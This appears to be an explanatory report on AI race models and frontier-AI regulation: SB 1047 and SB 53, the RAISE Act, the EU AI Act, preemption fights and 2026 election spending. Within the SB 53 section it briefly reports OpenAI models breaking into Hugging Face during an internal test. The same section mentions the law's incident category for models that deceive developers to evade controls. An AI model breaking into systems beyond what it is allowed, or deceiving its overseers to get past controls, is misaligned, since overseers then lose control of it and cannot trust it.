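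The claim that high risks make developers careful is also doubtful. With more than two developers, the middle range of risk grows and the range above it disappears, because a single unsafe competitor can win the race. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising an already high risk did not make people more careful.

Han and colleagues found that when the prize is many years away, developers care more about their everyday profits and tend to be careful even if the risk is small. In some of these cases, less monitoring would let them innovate faster and make them better off on average.

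#### Punishing the careless or rewarding the careful

The same researchers then studied incentives in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). In their model, safe developers can slow down an unsafe competitor, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows down the developer that takes it.

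In the middle range, punishment usually works better. It can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. With the speeds above, punishment strong enough to stop both completely lowers the risk above which safe behaviour prevails from 78% to 33%, so safe behaviour prevails across the whole middle range.

In the model, punishment causes over-regulation when the risk is low, if it is very effective and takes little from the developers that use it. Those developers drive out risk-takers even where everyone would gain from faster, riskier work, so innovation slows for too little extra safety. Rewards do not have this effect, because developers that give them lose ground to safe developers that do not, and risk-takers can then take over again if the risk is low.

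Rewards do much good in the middle range only if the speed gained is large relative to the speed given up. Suppose a safe developer gives up 0.5 units of speed to make another safe developer faster by 1 unit. By the paper's formula, developers that reward others can then prevail over unsafe ones at risks above 67% instead of 78%. Punishment works better than rewards in most cases, but rewards can do better if the developer giving them sacrifices a lot of speed and the recipient gains much more.

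Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medicines. This gives objectors a reasonable argument against heavy fines while experts disagree about the danger. A government could reward careful developers with faster reviews or cheaper access to computing power. But these rewards would speed up development, which could increase the danger if it comes from the speed of the whole industry, as in Gan's model.

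### Could developers slow down without a law?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to make. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why such an agreement is so hard to make. In their model, two firms develop a dangerous technology, and each can stop permanently at any time.

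If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at a predictable point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. But both may race until disaster if each would take long enough to learn that the other had stopped, or if each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop.

Faster news about a rival's actions does not always help. With moderate trust, a firm may prefer to wait until it sees its rival stop, and if both wait, neither stops. A common legal deadline would remove this problem because neither firm would have to stop first.

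#### Hidden capabilities

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the two firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. The result depends on how the hazard compares with the profits from going faster.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as the technology. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety. The firms then behave as follows, according to the paper's formulas.

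- If the hazard is below 5% a year, they race. Racing instead of keeping pace with safety brings extra growth worth more than the risk, even if both firms do it.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. Both prefer to keep pace, but neither can bring this about alone.
- Above 10%, racing forever is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

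This is the best theoretical support for the view that developers' own interests can lead them to act safely. It does not apply to firms whose technology is already far ahead of safety research, because the leader would rather keep racing than wait so long for safety to catch up. Amodei's request for an extra year or two of safety research suggests he thinks developers may soon be in this position.

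Embedded evaluators could also matter in the model, because a developer that secretly works at full speed on an unreleased AI model gains a lead that its rivals cannot easily remove once they find out. In the example above, a year of secret racing would give it a lead worth half a year's work at full speed.

Firms can tolerate longer secrecy when the hazard is higher. With profits discounted at 15% a year, the paper's formula gives a limit of about one year at a hazard of 5.5% and almost five years at 7%. If everything happened ten times as fast, which may be closer to the AI industry's pace, the limits would be about five weeks and less than six months. An evaluator who reports on unreleased models shortens the period of secrecy, so firms could keep to an agreement that would otherwise collapse. If the hazard is too low for firms to want an agreement, evaluators make no difference.

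In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, revealing capabilities often makes a race more dangerous, because teams choose their level of safety once and can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other later, so each has a reason to act safely while the other is watching. This second model is more realistic for disclosure rules, because real developers race more than once.

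### Fewer developers with more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the result is more likely to be disastrous.

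When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why company leaders warn of disaster and still invest billions. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure on them to cut safety.

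Gan also finds that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Each entrant makes the contest for the prize harder and leaves every developer with a smaller share of the danger to take into account.

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that licensing would leave a few large companies in control. In these models, the race would be safer with fewer companies. A licensing rule could therefore improve safety but harm customers, who would have less choice and probably pay more. A limit on development speed that applied to every company could reduce the danger without driving any of them out.

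The paper also warns against simply restricting computing power. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but if there are few firms, the extra resources can also make it safer because each firm can do more safety work. That weakens the case for a cap on computing power like the one Lifland prefers, unless the cap exempts safety research, as his proposal on AI research would also need to. A government project that puts safety first could also help, because private firms might become more cautious in response.

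Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about the effect of a single careful company. They expect rivals to slow down if one firm makes a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down after a large cut, but not by enough to replace a rule.

### A rule that nobody enforces

Most of these models assume that a rule works once it exists. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add regulators who have interests of their own, such as private audit firms that want to save money. A developer follows the rules if

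u × x × z > c

Here u is the penalty for breaking the safety rules, x is the share of users who trust AI enough to use it, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c is the cost of being safe. In the basic model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs them money, so they stop enforcing. z then falls to zero, and no penalty is large enough to make developers comply.

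A government can improve this by rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers, which works to some extent if the AI is not too risky for its users. Alternatively, users can refuse to trust AI that a careless regulator has approved, which works if enforcement is cheap enough. Users may be a weak check on frontier models, because the worst harms from those models would fall mostly on other people.

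A public agency may care about more than its budget, so the basic model is probably too pessimistic about it. The model applies better to auditors that companies choose and pay, as under the White House Accord. Supporters of mandates therefore need to explain who will reward careful auditors, since raising the fines would not reward them.

### The assumptions behind the disagreements

| Model | Assumption that matters most | When a common rule helps | Which side it supports |
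|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the danger | At every level of danger for which the paper reports results | Supporters of a limit on speed |
| Han and colleagues (2019) | Only the developers' own gains and losses count | At medium risks | Objectors if the risk is low, supporters if it is medium |
| Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*) | Firms can see and answer each other's moves | Mainly at medium risks | Objectors on limits to speed, supporters on evaluators |
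| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety compete for the same resources | When many firms compete | Supporters of common rules, but not of every limit on computing power |

The largest disagreement is about what developers gain by waiting. In Gan's model, half of the normal progress in safety knowledge comes with time alone, and the rest depends on how much computing power goes to safety. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Objectors who doubt that anyone knows how to make advanced AI safe could cite this result to oppose a slowdown. But the same doubt makes it harder to defend racing ahead, because the most capable models would still be dangerous when they arrived. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that the danger ends when fast progress does.

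The models also differ in how competitors can react. Gan's developers each choose a level of research once and cannot change it when a rival cheats or slows down. This assumption probably exaggerates the need for a law, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sometimes restrain each other by threatening to race. Such threats work only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, which is a reason to require evaluators before deciding whether to limit speed.

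None of the economic models includes a competitor that the rule doesn't cover, so they can't be used to assess the objection about China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to two countries. If so, an agreement would depend on how quickly each country could detect the other's unreleased AI models, and a secret government project would be harder to detect than one at a company with evaluators in its offices.

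## How the objections changed the laws, and what followed where laws passed

The common rules in the economic models are far stricter than any law a legislature has passed, partly because the industry's objections worked. California and New York dropped many of the requirements that companies disliked most. California's milder law and the EU's duties have now applied long enough for a first check of the objectors' predictions.

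### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Amendments weakened SB 1047 before it reached Governor Newsom. Besides the August 2024 amendments on criminal penalties and the new regulator, Anthropic's involvement led to changes making clear that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public, Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. That largely removed the threat of a fine for a developer that skipped its tests but whose model caused no harm.

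After the concessions, OpenAI and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, still asked Newsom to veto the bill. In a YouGov poll that month, nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

His reasons only partly matched the industry's. He thought the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a law about AI in high-risk settings, an approach close to a16z's proposal to regulate uses. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California, so the warning that companies might leave may have influenced him. But he had just signed 17 other AI bills, and his veto message rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Congress.

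Newsom then asked a group of researchers to propose new rules. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup and had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 to put its recommendations into law.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 again before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and gave "opposition concerns" as the reason.

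| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 before the last changes (2025) | SB 53 as signed (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spend over $100 million on training a model | Frontier developers with over $100 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

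The large cut in the penalty probably changed little. In the earlier example of two developers, skipping the tests earned a company an extra $150 million, so even a $10 million fine would not have stopped it.

Some less noticed changes may matter more. The higher revenue threshold spares newcomers some paperwork, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. A company with $300 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety plan.

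The public also lost access to companies' risk assessments of models they use only internally. The state receives summaries of these assessments and keeps them confidential. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, the kind of activity those assessments cover.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. A loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, so the state may still learn of some near misses. Companies also won a small preemption clause that stops California cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

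None of this had won over the main opponents when the committee wrote its analysis in September 2025. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it changed further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

### New York and Brussels

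New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also partly addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

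The industry had less success in Europe against the duties for frontier models. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

The discussion in Brussels soon turned to other parts of the Act. When Newsom signed SB 53, the law firm Freshfields noted that California was adding requirements while EU officials talked of a "stop the clock" to reduce companies' paperwork. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. A report that Europe has "delayed the AI Act" may therefore concern ordinary employers and software suppliers rather than frontier safety.

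### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

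The Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years and, in return, required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act that followed in July still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

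Even so, the terms offered to the industry got worse. In 2025 it could hope for a ten-year ban on state laws without accepting federal duties in exchange. By the end of 2026, the leading proposals contained strict federal duties and no preemption of state laws. But these were only proposals. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Congress still passed nothing. The objectors have so far avoided a federal mandate but have not eliminated the state ones.

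### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies used to spend modestly on politics. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have since given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave the network $25 million.

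Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. In July, Stan (2026) explained in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that one of the group's methods is to punish lawmakers who promote state AI rules.

Public First, the main network on the other side, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The company barred its money from being spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Smaller groups with money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

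Super PACs that support regulation spent $44.4 million and those that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures, which come from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. A second tracker shows a slightly higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The gap between the two sides was partly a choice, since Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, finished with more than $20 million unspent.

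#### The campaign against Alex Bores

The largest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

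Leading the Future kept one author of a safety law out of Congress, but the seat did not go to an opponent of such laws. The campaign may have had more effect on legislators in other states, though nobody can count the bills they decided not to write. Legislators considering a similar bill now know that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but also that supporters of safety laws might pay to defend them.

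#### The results in November

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. A committee's success rate is almost meaningless when it spends this way. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. The network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

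Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Its Republican arm and a committee that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost. Gage names thirteen candidates backed by the two networks who were on the ballot in November, leaving out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

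| | Backed by Leading the Future | Backed by Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1 won, 0 lost | 4 won, 0 lost |
| Republicans | 0 won, 3 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network backed the candidate. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, although Public First had spent over three times as much.

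The elections were also a poor measure of voters' views on safety mandates. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but data centres raise questions about electricity bills and land that have little to do with testing frontier models. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise emphasizes opposition to data centres.

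Scott Wiener's win may be the election result that matters most for future mandates. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was giving up, with support from Public First. Two years earlier, Pelosi had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047.

### Did companies and investors leave California?

OpenAI told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 could make businesses leave California. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and eleven months later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all still based in the state. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a California law about transgender pupils. A month later he came out in favour of SB 1047.

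The developers would still be subject to SB 53 if they moved, so their staying is weak evidence of how heavy its burden is. Any effect on location is more likely to appear in where companies open new offices than in where they keep their headquarters.

The R Street coalition warned that California would lose startups and the tax revenue they bring. Investment has not collapsed. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 share sale, while subject to all of SB 53's main duties. But investors had reasons unrelated to California law to put money into AI, such as the rapid growth in developers' sales. If investment would have doubled without the law, and the law reduced it by 10%, it would still have risen by 80% and nobody would notice the loss.

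Studying SB 53 in the way venture deals were studied under the GDPR would require frontier developers that the law does not cover but that are otherwise similar to those it does. America has hardly any, because the leading developers all serve Californians. The EU's duties would be easier to study. Such a study should count deals instead of dollars, because one share sale as large as Anthropic's would dominate the total.

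### Were models withheld, and did open releases end?

Objectors also expected developers to hold back models for fear of the law. Some models became harder to get in 2026, but the causes were the federal export-control directive in June and Anthropic's voluntary pause in general releases in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic also released new models that year.

These examples rule out a general halt to releases, but short delays could have gone unnoticed. A developer that held a model back for a week to finish a report required by SB 53 would have no reason to announce it.

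Objectors forecast that American companies would gradually stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. OpenAI published the weights of two fairly small models on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties began, and Amazon published those of Ergo in December 2026. The best open-weight models now come from China, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already kept their strongest models private in 2024, before any of these laws applied. Meta is a better test, since it had made open release its policy. In July 2025, before SB 53 became law, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to publish, and he gave safety as the reason.

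SB 53 omits the shutdown duty and the liability that most alarmed open-weight developers in SB 1047, so it did not test this forecast.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's prediction that a California law would start a patchwork of state laws has proved more accurate. New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own within a year of SB 53's signing, though so far only Illinois has added a major new requirement.

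### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have had to wait for several well-known AI products, and opponents of regulation often cite these delays, but the laws involved were usually not AI laws.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data-protection regulator wanted more information about privacy |
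| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to put off training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; the main dispute concerned personal data |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
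| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI did not name a law |

All five delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Meta's releases also suggest that it was not withholding models because it expected the Act's heavier duties. In July 2024 it released its largest text model, Llama 3.1 405B, in Europe as well as elsewhere, although by its own figures it had used nearly four times as much computing power as the threshold for those duties. The Llama 3.2 models it withheld two months later were much smaller. Sora also came late to Britain, where the AI Act does not apply.

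The delays are good evidence that European regulation can keep AI products from European customers. Meta's assistant took a year and a half to arrive. The delays also support the earlier finding that investors and companies fear unclear law, because Meta complained mainly that it could not predict what regulators would accept. But they are weak evidence about a law that requires a safety plan and incident reports, since neither Apple nor the Irish regulator was concerned with catastrophic risk.

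The clearest later case of Europeans losing access to frontier models had an American cause, the export-control directive of June 2026.

### Why the forecasts are hard to judge

The objectors' forecasts were mostly about SB 1047, which never took effect, so SB 53's first year is not a test of whether they were right. The forecasts may have been exaggerated from the start, or they may have been right about the original bill, with companies staying in California because legislators removed the audits and the release ban.

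Little time has also passed. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and the RAISE Act will not take effect until January 2027. Companies decide where to build laboratories years in advance. But the studies of the GDPR found the largest fall in investment within six months, so if SB 53 had affected startups as widely, a sharp early shock would probably have been visible by now.

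Few of the forecasts included a number or a date. A prediction that businesses might leave can't be proven wrong, because one could always leave later. Starting from Newsom's figure of 32 companies out of 50, an objector could have predicted in 2024 that fewer than 25 of the 50 largest AI companies would be in California by the end of 2027, which anyone could check.

Illinois may provide a harder test because its law requires the outside evaluation that California dropped. If a developer released a model in California but withheld it in Illinois, as Meta withheld its image models in Europe, the difference in law would be the most likely explanation, since investment and technology would be the same in both states.
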